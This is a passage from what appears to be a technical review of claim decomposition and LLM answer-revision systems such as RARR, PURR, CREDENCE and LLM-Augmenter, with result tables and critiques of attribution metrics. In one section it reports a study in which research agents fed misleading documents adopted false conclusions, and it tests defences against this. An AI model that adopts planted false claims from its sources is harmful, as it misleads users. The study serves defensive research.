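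Dynamic decomposition trains a small model to decide whether to split each claim in two again. The model's reward during training is how much a split raises the checker's confidence. On claims with two or four facts, the method raised confidence by 0.07 on average compared with four fixed ways of splitting. It also raised accuracy by 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only for claims from Perplexity's answers.

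For claims from ChatGPT's answers, accuracy often fell. With retrieved passages and four facts per claim, dynamic decomposition gave the highest confidence of the five methods but the lowest accuracy, 0.652 compared with 0.809 to 0.887 for the others. Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to a checker too weak for these harder claims. Training on confidence can evidently raise a checker's confidence without improving its accuracy. The experiment compares only ways of splitting claims and doesn't test leaving them whole, so it doesn't show whether to split them at all.

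*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also trains a splitter to suit its checker. Tran, Mai and Le (2026) report in *CREDENCE* that this improved macro F1 by up to 6.24 points.

### Claims with numbers

Splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts less accurate in *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025). The paper used QuanTemp, a set of real-world claims about quantities and dates, and gave the models three snippets of evidence per claim.

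The researchers attribute this to "reasoning drift", in which a model starts on a correct line of reasoning and then abandons it because it misreads some of the evidence. In their example, a claim says that Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion Kenyan shillings in 2021. One source gives this figure and another gives 3,718 million US dollars, about the same amount. The model treated the two figures as conflicting and did not accept the claim. It had not split the claim in this case, but splitting adds questions, and each one gives a model more information to reconcile.

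Chungkham and colleagues estimate that reasoning drift affects about 34% of the claims in QuanTemp. Their solution keeps the claim whole. The model reasons through it several times, and a second model, trained for this purpose, selects the most convincing attempt. The adaptive version, which makes extra attempts only for harder claims, performed 18.8% better than a single attempt.

### CREDENCE and the rule for combining verdicts

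CREDENCE is a splitter that checks its own output. It uses simple rules to detect dropped names, dates and numbers, claims that still contain two statements, and near-duplicates, then repairs these errors. Tran, Mai and Le compared it with the FActScore prompt, using one checker, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on NLI. The table gives accuracy.

| Dataset | Whole claims | Split by CREDENCE | Split by the FActScore prompt |
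|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |

CREDENCE did better than checking whole claims on all five datasets, while the FActScore prompt lost 9 points on FEVER and 20 on CovidFact. The FActScore prompt sometimes changed a claim's meaning. In one case it dropped the number from "1,000 years", and in another it turned what people said they thought into a plain statement of what they believed.

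It is unclear how much of the gain comes from splitting, partly because the paper describes two rules for combining the verdicts. The rule in the description of the experiment is a majority vote of the sub-claims, but the discussion of SciFact explicitly rules that out and treats the whole claim as refuted if even one sub-claim is refuted.

The paper's worked example fits only the stricter rule. Its two claims about a gene's effects on neurons differ only in whether the gene delays or causes the loss of certain cells. Each claim splits into three sub-claims, and the checker supported all three for one claim but refuted the third for the other. A majority vote would have accepted both claims. Tran and colleagues probably used the stricter rule, at least on SciFact, but the paper doesn't make clear which rule they used on the other datasets.

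The rule matters because it makes "refuted" a more common verdict. SciFact has 124 refuted and 64 supported claims, so a program that rejected every claim would be right 66% of the time, more often than the checker was with whole claims. Only 12% of the SciFact claims join separate statements with a word such as "and", so splitting these claims can't by itself explain a gain of 26 points. Some of the gain may come from the checker rejecting more claims. The researchers also excluded FEVER claims without enough evidence and PubHealth claims that were unproven, but claims that no passage supports are a common problem in attribution.

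### Citations that belong to the whole sentence

When a system splits a sentence that already has citations, it also has to decide which citation goes with which sub-claim. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, faced this problem in a test where models answer questions about videos and cite moments in the picture or sound. They split each cited sentence into atomic facts and give every fact all of the sentence's citations. Recall is the share of facts that these citations together fully support. Precision is the share of fact-citation pairs in which the citation supports the fact.

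In the earlier lighthouse example, passage A supported the first half of a sentence and passage B the second half. At the sentence level, both citations count as correct and precision is 100%. Splitting the sentence gives two facts with two citations each. The citation supports the fact in only two of these four pairs, so precision falls to 50%. With three facts and three citations that each support a different fact, it would fall to 33%. Recall stays at 100% in both cases.

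Fact-level precision can therefore be low because of how the measure assigns citations, even if every citation in the answer is useful. This may partly explain the low scores in the study. On the Video-MMMU questions, human annotators gave Gemini 3 Pro 24.8 out of 100 for attribution, which combines precision and recall, although it answered 86% of the questions correctly. Like FActScore, Wan and colleagues scored facts because one sentence can mix true and false information.

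### Giving each sub-claim its own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that earlier studies disagreed partly because they paired sub-claims with evidence in different ways. Some studies selected evidence for each sub-claim, while others reused the whole claim's evidence for every sub-claim.

To test this, the researchers took rumours that people had posted on Twitter during five news events. PHEMEPlus, an existing dataset, links these rumours to news articles from within two days of the event. The researchers kept 399 complex claims, had GPT-3.5 split them into sub-claims in the style of FActScore, and checked the results by hand, which left them with 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students labelled the sub-claims true, false or unverified and marked the shortest set of sentences that justified each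 label. More than one student labelled 300 of the sub-claims so that the researchers could measure agreement, but only one student labelled each of the others.

A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each complete claim was true or false. The evidence and sub-claim labels it received varied between runs. Some prompts included the students' labels, which showed which parts of the claim were true. Others included labels that Qwen3-14B had predicted itself, or no labels.

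| Evidence | Labels for the sub-claims | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| For the whole claim, without splitting | None | 0.5643 |
| For the whole claim, repeated for each sub-claim | Human | 0.5872 |
| Separate for each sub-claim | Human | **0.6268** |
| For the whole claim, repeated for each sub-claim | None | 0.5808 |
| Separate for each sub-claim | None | 0.5485 |
| For the whole claim, repeated for each sub-claim | Predicted | 0.4335 |
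| Separate for each sub-claim | Predicted | 0.5964 |

With the human labels, splitting claims raised macro F1 by 0.0625 when the evidence was separate but by only 0.0229 when it was repeated, a difference of about 0.04. The smaller gain was not statistically significant.

Without labels, the order was reversed. Separate evidence scored 0.0158 below the run without splitting, and repeated evidence scored slightly above it, though by balanced accuracy both were slightly better than not splitting. Matching the evidence to the sub-claims was therefore not enough on its own. The model also needed labels showing which sub-claims were true, which a real system doesn't have.

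The runs with predicted labels come closest to real use, though people still chose their separate evidence. With this evidence, the score was 0.0321 higher than without splitting, but it also varied by about that much between runs. With repeated evidence, the score fell sharply to 0.4335. These runs seem to have used a smaller test set of 240 sub-claims, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

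The researchers also tried two other datasets, which had neither human labels for the sub-claims nor separate evidence. Repeating the evidence lowered macro F1 from 0.7550 to 0.6878 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and from 0.7365 to 0.7252 on COVID-Fact, though the COVID-Fact difference could be due to chance.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a predictor does less damage by labelling a doubtful sub-claim "unverified" than by guessing. They compared Qwen3-14B, which labelled 15.8% of sub-claims "unverified", with a smaller trained network that did so for 35%. The network was worse at labelling sub-claims, with a macro F1 of 45.8 compared with 56.9, but using its labels led to similar results for complete claims (0.5839 with separate evidence and 0.4416 with repeated evidence). Its caution also meant that it detected only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen3-14B detected 31%.

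### How far this explains the conflicting results

Evidence matching fits the results in *MiniCheck*, where every atomic fact was checked against the same document and splitting brought no consistent gain. It fits the results of Hu and colleagues less well, because they searched separately for each sub-claim and splitting still lowered MiniCheck's score on WiCE by 3 to 9 points. One possible reason is that automatic search finds worse evidence than a person would select. But two of the same splitters improved AlignScore's results with the same kind of search, so the checker must matter as well.

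The choice of splitter also matters. In Tran, Mai and Le's test on CovidFact, the same checker gained 2 points with one splitter and lost 20 with another. The studies also combine verdicts differently. Some require every sub-claim to pass, others take a harmonic mean, and Akhter and colleagues use a language model to produce the overall verdict. So evidence matching is probably one of several causes.

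The studies also differ in what they test. Akhter and colleagues judge whether a rumour is true overall, which can differ from whether a passage supports all of it. One claim in their dataset is an early report that a Germanwings plane with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. There were 150 people on board, so the students labelled the sub-claim about the number false, but the dataset counts the whole claim as true because the number was a minor error in a breaking story. The claim would fail the AIS test, and a revision system should correct the number.

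A system that revises claims has to find the faulty part of a sentence, even if splitting the sentence doesn't make its verdicts more accurate. To reduce the number of checks, it could check whole sentences first and split only those that fail. If an answer has 100 sentences with three sub-claims each and 80 sentences pass, this takes 160 checks instead of 300. A mostly correct sentence may pass the first check despite its error, so this approach suits checkers that handle whole sentences well.

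## RARR: researching an answer and then revising it

RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, generates questions about a whole text without first splitting it into claims. It then searches the web for answers and changes the text where it conflicts with a source. Gao and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, released RARR in October 2022, and several later revision systems build on it or use it as a baseline.

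Two earlier systems, EFEC and LaMDA, also searched for evidence and then rewrote text, but both learned to edit from thousands of training examples. RARR mostly relies on prompts with a few worked examples, so it can revise text from any model without retraining that model. RARR sent these prompts to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM and the other models in the original tests are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

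RARR takes a text *x* and returns a revised text *y* and an attribution report *A*, a short list of passages meant to support *y*. Gao and colleagues avoid calling the task fact-checking, because a text can match its sources and still be wrong.

### The algorithm

1. PaLM reads the text and writes questions covering everything in it that needs checking. RARR runs this step three times, with some randomness, and pools the questions.
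2. Google Search returns five web pages for each question.
3. RARR moves a window of four sentences across each page, breaking at headings, to produce candidate passages.
4. A smaller model scores each passage for its relevance to the question, and RARR keeps the best passage for each question.
5. For each question, PaLM works out which answer the text implies and which answer the passage implies, then decides whether they agree.
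6. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the wrong words and rewrites the text with as few changes as possible. RARR rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.
7. RARR selects up to five passages for the attribution report.

Steps 5 and 6 handle one question at a time, and each edit starts from the text that the previous one produced, so the order of the questions can matter. If two passages give different dates for the same event, the text may end up with the date from whichever passage RARR processed last.

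The passages in the report are the set that maximises

Cover(*A*) = sum over questions *q* of [ maximum over passages *e* in *A* of *S*(*q*, *e*) ]

where *S*(*q*, *e*) is the relevance score from step 4. One passage that answers two questions well can take the place of two passages that answer one each. But a passage can be relevant to a question without supporting what the text says about it, so the report may include passages that support nothing in the text. The limit of five comes from 30 examples that the researchers inspected by hand, in which five passages were enough to support the whole text.

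### The nasal-cycle example

All three prompts (for questions, agreement and editing) include an example about the nose that the researchers wrote to show PaLM what to do. The claims in the example are that the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, that it does so about every 45 minutes during sleep, that this prevents a buildup of mucus, and that it is called the nasal cycle.

The first prompt contains four questions: whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. The other two prompts cover only how often. The passage for that question cites a small 2016 study in the journal *PLOS One* and gives an average of about two hours, which disagrees with the 45 minutes implied by the text. In the editing prompt, the 45 minutes is marked as the error and the sentence becomes "When you sleep, you switch about every 2 hours," while the rest of the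 text stays the same. This edit changes 7 characters in a text of 170, well within the limits in step 6.

The correction is also wrong. The revised sentence is about sleep, but the passage doesn't mention sleep. The study appears to be *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle* (Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues, 2016), which recorded the airflow through the nostrils of 33 people for 24 hours. The cycle lasted 2.02 hours on average when people were awake and 4.5 hours when they slept. The error arose because the question about how often the nostrils switch left out the condition "when you sleep".

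Step 5 is a weaker check than the AIS test because it compares only the answers to one question, while the AIS test requires the source to support everything in a statement. The comparison can also be loose. In another prompt example, the text names Michael Lloyd as the producer of "(I've Had) The Time of My Life", and the passage mentions his 2010 remix. The prompt labels this as agreement, although someone can remix a song without having produced the original.

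### Measuring attribution and preservation

An editor could score 100% on attribution by replacing the text with any document it had retrieved, because the document supports itself. The new text might have nothing to do with the user's question. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure preservation, which is how much of the original text remains after the revision.

RARR's attribution score is the share of sentences that human raters judge to be fully supported by the report. RARR scores sentences because linguists don't agree on what a claim is. The instructions to raters are strict. One example has three sentences: South Carolina won the 2017 women's college basketball tournament, the final score was 67–55, and the final took place in Dallas. The first passage reports that South Carolina won a national championship 67–55 but doesn't identify the tournament. The second places the last rounds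 of the 2017 tournament in Dallas. Raters have to reject the first two sentences and accept only the third.

Preservation has two parts. The first is an intent score, which is 1 if raters judge that the revision completely preserves the original's intent and 0 otherwise. Raters ignore differences in facts, so two texts that give different budgets for Britain's National Health Service have the same intent if they cover the same points in similar detail.

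The second part penalises unnecessary changes to the wording:

Pres_Lev(*x*, *y*) = max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0)

Lev(*x*, *y*) is the edit distance, the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn *x* into *y*. For the nasal-cycle text, the score is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96.

The combined preservation score is the product of the two parts. It is 0 if the intent changes, and otherwise it equals the edit-distance score. The overall score, F1_AP, is the harmonic mean of attribution (*A*) and combined preservation (*P*):

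F1_AP = 2*AP* / (*A* + *P*)

An editor that pastes in an unrelated document gets *A* = 100 and *P* = 0, so its overall score is 0.

### Results against EFEC and LaMDA

The main tests used three sets of 150 texts each. PaLM wrote long-form answers to factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset for the first set, and step-by-step reasoning for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA for the second. One StrategyQA text compares the heights of Mount Wycheproof and Mount Everest to conclude that Edmund Hillary would find Wycheproof easy. The third set contains answers that LaMDA gave in conversations from the QReCC dataset.

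*Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021) introduced EFEC, which edits single claims. Its training data came from FEVER, a dataset whose annotators altered facts from Wikipedia. The version compared with RARR learned to recover the original fact from the altered claim and some evidence.

Thorne and Vlachos recognised that evidence can support a rewritten claim even if the rewrite doesn't correct the original error. For example, a system could change a claim that France is in South America to "France is a republic", which the evidence supports, but the right correction is that France is in Europe. In their human evaluation with retrieved evidence, the evidence supported 64.7% of this version's outputs, but only 48.9% counted as successful corrections. Some of the difference may come from claims that needed no correction.

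*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google chatbot that drafts a reply, searches for evidence and writes a new reply. It learned this from people who researched and rewrote its statements. In one conversation, its draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, which is implausible because his career was mostly over before her first solo exhibitions. The search found no evidence for this, so the final reply mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. This works in a conversation, but it replaces the original claim with a different one.

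Gao and colleagues gave EFEC the passages that RARR had found, so that the comparison tested only the editing. LaMDA used its own research step, with each text as its draft. Because LaMDA is designed for conversation, they added an invented request, "Tell me something interesting", before texts that had no request. All scores in the table are percentages, and human raters gave the attribution and intent scores.

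| Texts | System | Attribution, before → after | Intent | Edit distance | Combined preservation | F1_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 39.1 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 39.6 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Natural Questions | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 83.1 | **57.0** |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
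| StrategyQA | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| StrategyQA | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 84.6 | **45.9** |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| QReCC | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| QReCC | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 78.1 | **41.5** |

(Combined preservation is an average over texts, so it differs from the product of the two averages.)

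EFEC reached higher attribution than RARR on all three sets but preserved very little of the original text. On Natural Questions, its attribution was 4.9 points higher and its preservation was 72.7 points lower. RARR raised attribution by 8.0 points on Natural Questions, 7.0 on StrategyQA and 15.1 on QReCC. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 13 points, but its table shows 15.1. After revision, more than half of the sentences on Natural Questions and about seven in ten on the other two sets were still not fully supported.

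One example shows how differently the three systems edit. The original text states that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which began in 2014 and reported in 2016. The commission actually reported in November 2015. EFEC cut the text to one sentence about the year the commission began, which was fully supported but left out most of the information. LaMDA wrote a chatty sentence about minimum salaries. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept everything else.

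EFEC often shortened texts in this way, probably because its training examples were single sentences. This raised its attribution score, since one sentence is usually easier to support than several. LaMDA had not been trained to preserve a draft. Gao and colleagues accept that the comparison is not entirely fair, and present it mainly as evidence that neither system was designed for this task.

The overall score, F1_AP, also favours editors that change very little. On Natural Questions, 35.4% of sentences had support before any editing, so a system that attached RARR's report and left every text unchanged would have a preservation of 100 and an F1_AP of 52.3. That is only 4.7 points below RARR and far above EFEC. On StrategyQA, the unchanged texts would score 39.4 and RARR scores 45.9. The gap is largest on QReCC, where the unchanged texts would score 23.3 and RARR scores 41.5.

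To estimate how well an editor could do, the researchers revised 30 of the Natural Questions texts themselves until they judged every sentence to be supported. Their edits scored 88% for preservation, which gives an F1_AP of 93.6. RARR changed about as much of the text, but fewer than half of its sentences were supported. This suggests that its main weakness was trouble finding the right evidence and the right words to change, rather than editing too little. The human score is rough because the researchers judged their own edits.

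The researchers also tested whether the revised texts still answered the original questions. When PaLM extracted short answers from the Natural Questions texts, RARR's revisions raised accuracy by about 5%. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by up to 2.6% for all three systems. The researchers suspect that misleading evidence was partly responsible.

RARR also improved attribution in a later test with other models. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran it with GPT-3.5, Gemini and two Llama models. On answers to Natural Questions, editing raised an automatic attribution score with all four models, by about 5 to 12 percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the score rose from 50.8% to 55.6%.

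### Testing the parts separately

Gao and colleagues removed or replaced one part of RARR at a time to find out what each part contributes. They scored these runs with auto-AIS, the automatic version of the AIS test, and with edit distance alone. Auto-AIS tends to count some unsupported sentences as supported, so its scores are higher than human scores.

| Version | Texts | Attribution, before → after | Edit distance | F1_AP |
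|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | Natural Questions | 45.6 → 54.9 | 89.6 | 68.1 |
| Full RARR | StrategyQA | 37.6 → 45.1 | 89.9 | 60.0 |
| Full RARR | QReCC | 18.8 → 29.4 | 80.2 | 43.1 |
| No agreement check | Natural Questions | 45.6 → 50.6 | 82.6 | 62.8 |
| No agreement check | StrategyQA | 37.8 → 46.9 | 83.4 | 60.0 |
| No agreement check | QReCC | 18.8 → 28.8 | 72.0 | 41.2 |
| Whole text as the query | Natural Questions | 45.4 → 47.2 | 98.4 | 63.8 |
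| Whole text as the query | StrategyQA | 39.4 → 30.3 | 98.8 | 46.4 |
| Whole text as the query | QReCC | 19.7 → 20.6 | 96.3 | 34.0 |
| Each sentence as a query | Natural Questions | 49.1 → 52.1 | 97.0 | 67.8 |
| Each sentence as a query | StrategyQA | 43.7 → 44.3 | 98.8 | 61.2 |
| Each sentence as a query | QReCC | 19.0 → 19.6 | 97.0 | 32.6 |

Without the agreement check, PaLM edits the text for every passage, which lowered preservation by 6 to 8 points. In one case, the text attributed the arrival of the crown-of-thorns starfish at the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. The passage described ballast water from ships as a major route for non-native marine species but didn't mention this starfish. PaLM still replaced the currents with ballast water. But on StrategyQA, attribution was slightly higher without the check.

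The check also keeps RARR from changing sentences that need no correction. Among Natural Questions texts that had near-perfect attribution from the start, RARR left 90% unchanged. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) criticises the task Thorne and Vlachos set for EFEC because it requires a system to alter a claim even when the evidence already supports it.

Searching with the whole text worked poorly because the results didn't focus on the parts that lacked support. On Natural Questions, searching with single sentences gave nearly as high an F1_AP as asking questions. Its F1_AP was slightly higher on StrategyQA but much lower on QReCC (32.6 compared with 43.1). The good scores are misleading, because this version barely edited the texts. On StrategyQA, it raised attribution by 0.6 points, compared with 7.5 for full RARR. Its F1_AP there was high because it started from a higher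 attribution score and changed almost nothing.

The starting score is probably higher because a search for a sentence tends to find pages that resemble it. PaLM's answers to Natural Questions often sound like Wikipedia, so Gao and colleagues repeated the test without Wikipedia in the search results. On Natural Questions, F1_AP fell from 67.8 to 60.3 with sentences as queries and from 68.1 to 64.3 with questions. On StrategyQA, questions went from slightly behind sentences to slightly ahead, at 57.6 against 56.7. Searching with questions therefore depends less on finding a page with similar wording.

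Replacing Google with Bing changed the results by less than 1%, and a version that used GPT-3 instead of PaLM scored slightly higher. Model size mattered more. On Natural Questions, using a 62-billion-parameter PaLM throughout lowered attribution after editing from 54.9% to 49.9%, but using it only to write the questions lowered attribution to just 54.6%. Gao and colleagues conclude that size is more important for the editor. Their StrategyQA results fit this less well, because using the smaller model only for the questions lowered attribution from 45.1% to 40.5%, and using it for the editing too lowered it only to 38.3%.

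### When the evidence misleads the editor

Asking a neutral question can lower RARR's score. One text claimed that Georgia is known as the Peach State but California produces the most peaches. Using that sentence as the search query found an article that also named California as the top producer. RARR's question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. RARR had to edit the text, which lowered its preservation score, while the version that searched with the sentence could cite the older article and leave the text unchanged. The overall score therefore favors searches that confirm what the text already claims. However, a newer article can also be wrong, and RARR cannot determine which of the two is more reliable.

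RARR also has no rule for conflicting sources. Gao and colleagues use the permissive rule, under which one supporting source is enough, and let the user judge the sources. A user can limit the search to trusted documents.

RARR sometimes introduced an error into a correct text. One text stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that broadcast reruns many years later. Because the page named a different channel, the editor changed NBC to MeTV but kept the original dates. The revised sentence is false and isn't supported by the page, which gives no dates.

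### Corrections that don't carry through

RARR doesn't revise conclusions that depend on a fact it has changed. In one StrategyQA text, Homer Simpson has five fingers, so he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a source that gives him four fingers and corrected the number, but it left the conclusion unchanged, even though he would now need his second hand.

The editing prompt may have encouraged this. One of its seven worked examples is about a company supposedly founded in 1854, with a history of more than 160 years. The example changes the founding year to 1905 but keeps the 160 years, which the company couldn't then have reached by 2022. Gao and colleagues suggest another round of editing to make the text consistent.

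### Unsupported claims left standing

RARR changes a claim only when the evidence it finds disagrees with it, so claims for which it finds no evidence stay in the text. Some of these are true and need no source, such as the obvious statement that video games require electricity, for which the search found only pages on related subjects. Others are made up, and the editor should have removed them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to keep unattributed claims, and add that deciding which ones need a source can be subjective.

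The revised text comes with a list of sources, but they may support only some of its sentences. This can mislead readers into assuming that the whole text has support, so the researchers recommend marking the unsupported parts, for example with the automatic attribution score.

Some claims may stay unsupported because RARR doesn't ask about them, though researchers disagree about how often it misses questions. In a manual check of 40 examples, Gao and colleagues found that the questions covered every aspect of the text more than 80% of the time. Yan and colleagues say the questions are often irrelevant or incomplete. In their example, a text described Mount Rainier as one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes because so many people live near it. The system asked how tall the mountain was, which was irrelevant, and didn't ask why it was dangerous. They also point out that RARR doesn't combine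 passages from different pages to support a sentence containing several facts.

Three further tests exposed the method's limits:

- On summaries of news articles, automatic attribution fell from 18.3% to 16.9%. The articles were often about little-known people, and a search could return someone else with the same name.
- On explanations for questions from an online forum, it rose only from 18.5% to 18.9%. Many of these texts contained opinions, and some rested on a false premise. They needed a complete rewrite, which the limit on large edits prevents.
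- On explanations for exam questions, it rose by 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject, but RARR did poorly on mathematical reasoning.

The limit of 50 characters also makes it hard to delete an unsupported sentence, since most sentences are longer than that.

RARR was also slow and used a lot of computing power. If the three rounds of questioning produce eight different questions, RARR needs eight searches, eight agreement checks and up to eight edits. According to *PURR* (2023), which introduces a smaller editor, RARR took about 40 seconds to edit one statement and ran on dozens of Google's specialised AI chips. *RAC* (2024), which presents a competing system, reports that RARR took 70 times as long as retrieval-augmented generation without any correction. To address this, Gao and colleagues had already suggested using a large model to generate examples of edits and training a smaller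 model on them.

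## Revision systems after RARR

Most later revision systems address one of RARR's weaknesses: it requires a lot of computation, it starts revising only after the model has finished writing, it leaves some unsupported claims in place, or its edits introduce errors.

### Training a small editor on corrupted text

To reduce the cost, *PURR* trains a small editor on correct texts that a large model has deliberately damaged:

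1. A web search for one of about 6,000 questions returns pages, and a scoring model selects up to four relevant passages.
2. GPT-3.5 summarises these passages. The summary serves as the correct text.
3. GPT-3.5 adds errors typical of language models, such as wrong names, dates, numbers and roles.
4. A small model, T5-large, learns to turn the damaged text back into the summary, using the passages as evidence.

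In one example, the summary described Dan Campbell as the new head coach of the Detroit Lions, with 23 years of NFL experience. The damaged version called him an assistant coach with 19 years. If a question had fewer than four relevant passages, the researchers added irrelevant ones so that the editor would learn to ignore them. The whole dataset cost about $250.

PURR's trained editor needed about 2 seconds per text on one graphics card, compared with RARR's 40. It also reads all the passages at once, so it can combine them. In one text, it used one source to correct the date of the first French driving licence and another to correct the date of the first American one. On RARR's three test sets, PURR's F1_AP was 72.2, 62.3 and 47.7, compared with 67.2, 59.6 and 42.2 for RARR. These are automatic scores, and no human raters checked whether the edits preserved the original intent.

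A better editor alone could not have fixed most of the remaining failures. The researchers examined 20 texts that still had low attribution after editing. In nine, the search had missed the best evidence, and in seven, the questions had not covered everything in the text. They blamed the editor for only one. That text credited James Marion Sims with the first caesarean section, in the United States in 1846. The search had found passages about much older operations, including one in 1610. The editor kept Sims's name but changed the year to 1610, two centuries before he was born, and moved the operation to Britain. This edit raised the automatic attribution score from 0.00 to 0.20.

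### Checking the answer before the user sees it

*Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) presented LLM-Augmenter, which checks a draft and has the model rewrite it before the user sees it, whereas RARR and PURR start from a finished answer. The system retrieves evidence and gives it to ChatGPT, which writes a draft. A separate module compares the draft with the evidence. If the draft fails, the module adds feedback to the prompt and ChatGPT writes a new answer, repeating until a draft passes.

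In the paper's example, a user asks which 2013 Los Angeles Galaxy player came from a team with 12 international titles. ChatGPT names Jaime Penedo and adds that his former club, C.S.D. Municipal, has 12 such titles. The feedback confirms the transfer but says the evidence doesn't include the number of titles.

Most of the experiments used a simpler check that measured how many words the answer shared with the evidence. If the score was too low, the system sent ChatGPT a fixed message to try again because its response was inconsistent with the evidence. With retrieved evidence, this raised the overlap score from 35.0 to 36.4 in conversations about news and from 34.1 to 37.4 in customer service. Some gain was to be expected, since the loop selected answers by the same score the researchers reported. Word overlap is also a poor test of support, and the customer-service answers became about 38%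 longer.

Detailed feedback brought no further gain on this measure. When ChatGPT criticised its own customer-service drafts, the score was 37.1, about the same as with the fixed message. Peng and colleagues suspected that detailed criticism would help more on complex tasks.

The loop often calls the model twice for one answer, which makes the user wait. It also regenerates the whole answer, so a correct sentence in the first draft may be different or missing in the second.

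### What replaced them

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, but newer ones use similar ideas. Several recent editing systems prompt a general language model instead of using a specially trained one like PURR. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), for instance, hides the doubtful words in a claim, retrieves similar sentences from a collection of texts, and has a language model fill the gaps. Like LLM-Augmenter, *FactCorrector* (2026) separates criticism from correction. A critic model gives feedback, which a second model uses to correct a long answer.

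Another approach uses corrected answers as training data. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, describes RAG-HAT, in which a detector finds and describes errors in a model's answers and GPT-4 rewrites them. Training on the rewritten answers teaches the original model to prefer accurate answers, so it makes fewer errors.

Early checks matter more when an agent searches repeatedly. *SoK* points out that the agent may base its next search on an unsupported claim from an early draft, which can reinforce the error. But an early check doesn't help if it is prone to the same errors as the draft. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) identifies two common causes of this problem: the same model writes and checks the text, and all the evidence comes from one search system. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free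 Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, similarly argues that the value of a second pass depends on the information it has that the first pass lacked.

### Dealing with claims that lack support

Invented claims could survive RARR's revision simply because no source discussed them. Zhu and colleagues, whose study exposed research agents to misleading documents, also tested a refinement agent that handles such claims explicitly. Once the report is finished, this agent picks out the claims that matter to the conclusion and searches for evidence on each. It then does one of three things:

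- If the evidence supports the claim, the agent leaves it unchanged.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the agent corrects it.
- In all other cases, the agent qualifies the claim or removes it.

The test was demanding because the refinement agent used the same language model as the original agent and searched the same sources, including the misleading documents. Zhu and colleagues used 100 research tasks and one agent framework, DeerFlow, with three models. They also tried adding an instruction to the original request to verify important claims and qualify or omit poorly supported ones. The table shows how many reports adopted the false conclusion, as a range across the three models.

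| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Refinement agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The refinement agent helped with all three models, but 58% of the weakest model's reports still adopted the false conclusion. That model did worse with both defences combined than with either alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the refinement agent may find the misleading documents again and accept them. The claim would still pass the AIS test, since a source supports it.

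Five models with access to search, including all three used here, had judged every one of the documents misleading when asked to check it separately. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend checking evidence whenever it enters the research process as well as at the end. Their results count only adopted false conclusions, not any sound claims that the refinement agent weakened or removed.

### Damage done by revision

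In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much sound content research agents lose when they revise a report. They gave five agents 266 research questions, each with a list of points that experts thought a good report should cover. After the first draft, they gave each agent one of three kinds of feedback: a request to add a missing point (content feedback), a request to change only the structure or style (format feedback), or just an instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. A language model wrote the content and format feedback, and the researchers checked a sample and found it realistic.

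The agents made the requested change in 86% to 99% of cases, but they also damaged other parts of the report. The break rate is the share of points fully or partly covered in the first draft that the revision covered less well. The last two columns of the table show the change, in percentage points, in the share of cited claims that their sources support, averaged over the three question sets.

| Agent | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Citation support, content feedback | Citation support, format feedback |
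|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 29.7% | 14.8% | −14.5 | −14.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 34.3% | 27.8% | −19.5 | −33.8 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6% | 23.9% | −6.9 | −3.6 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 31.5% | 23.2% | not tested | not tested |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | −4.8 | −2.3 |

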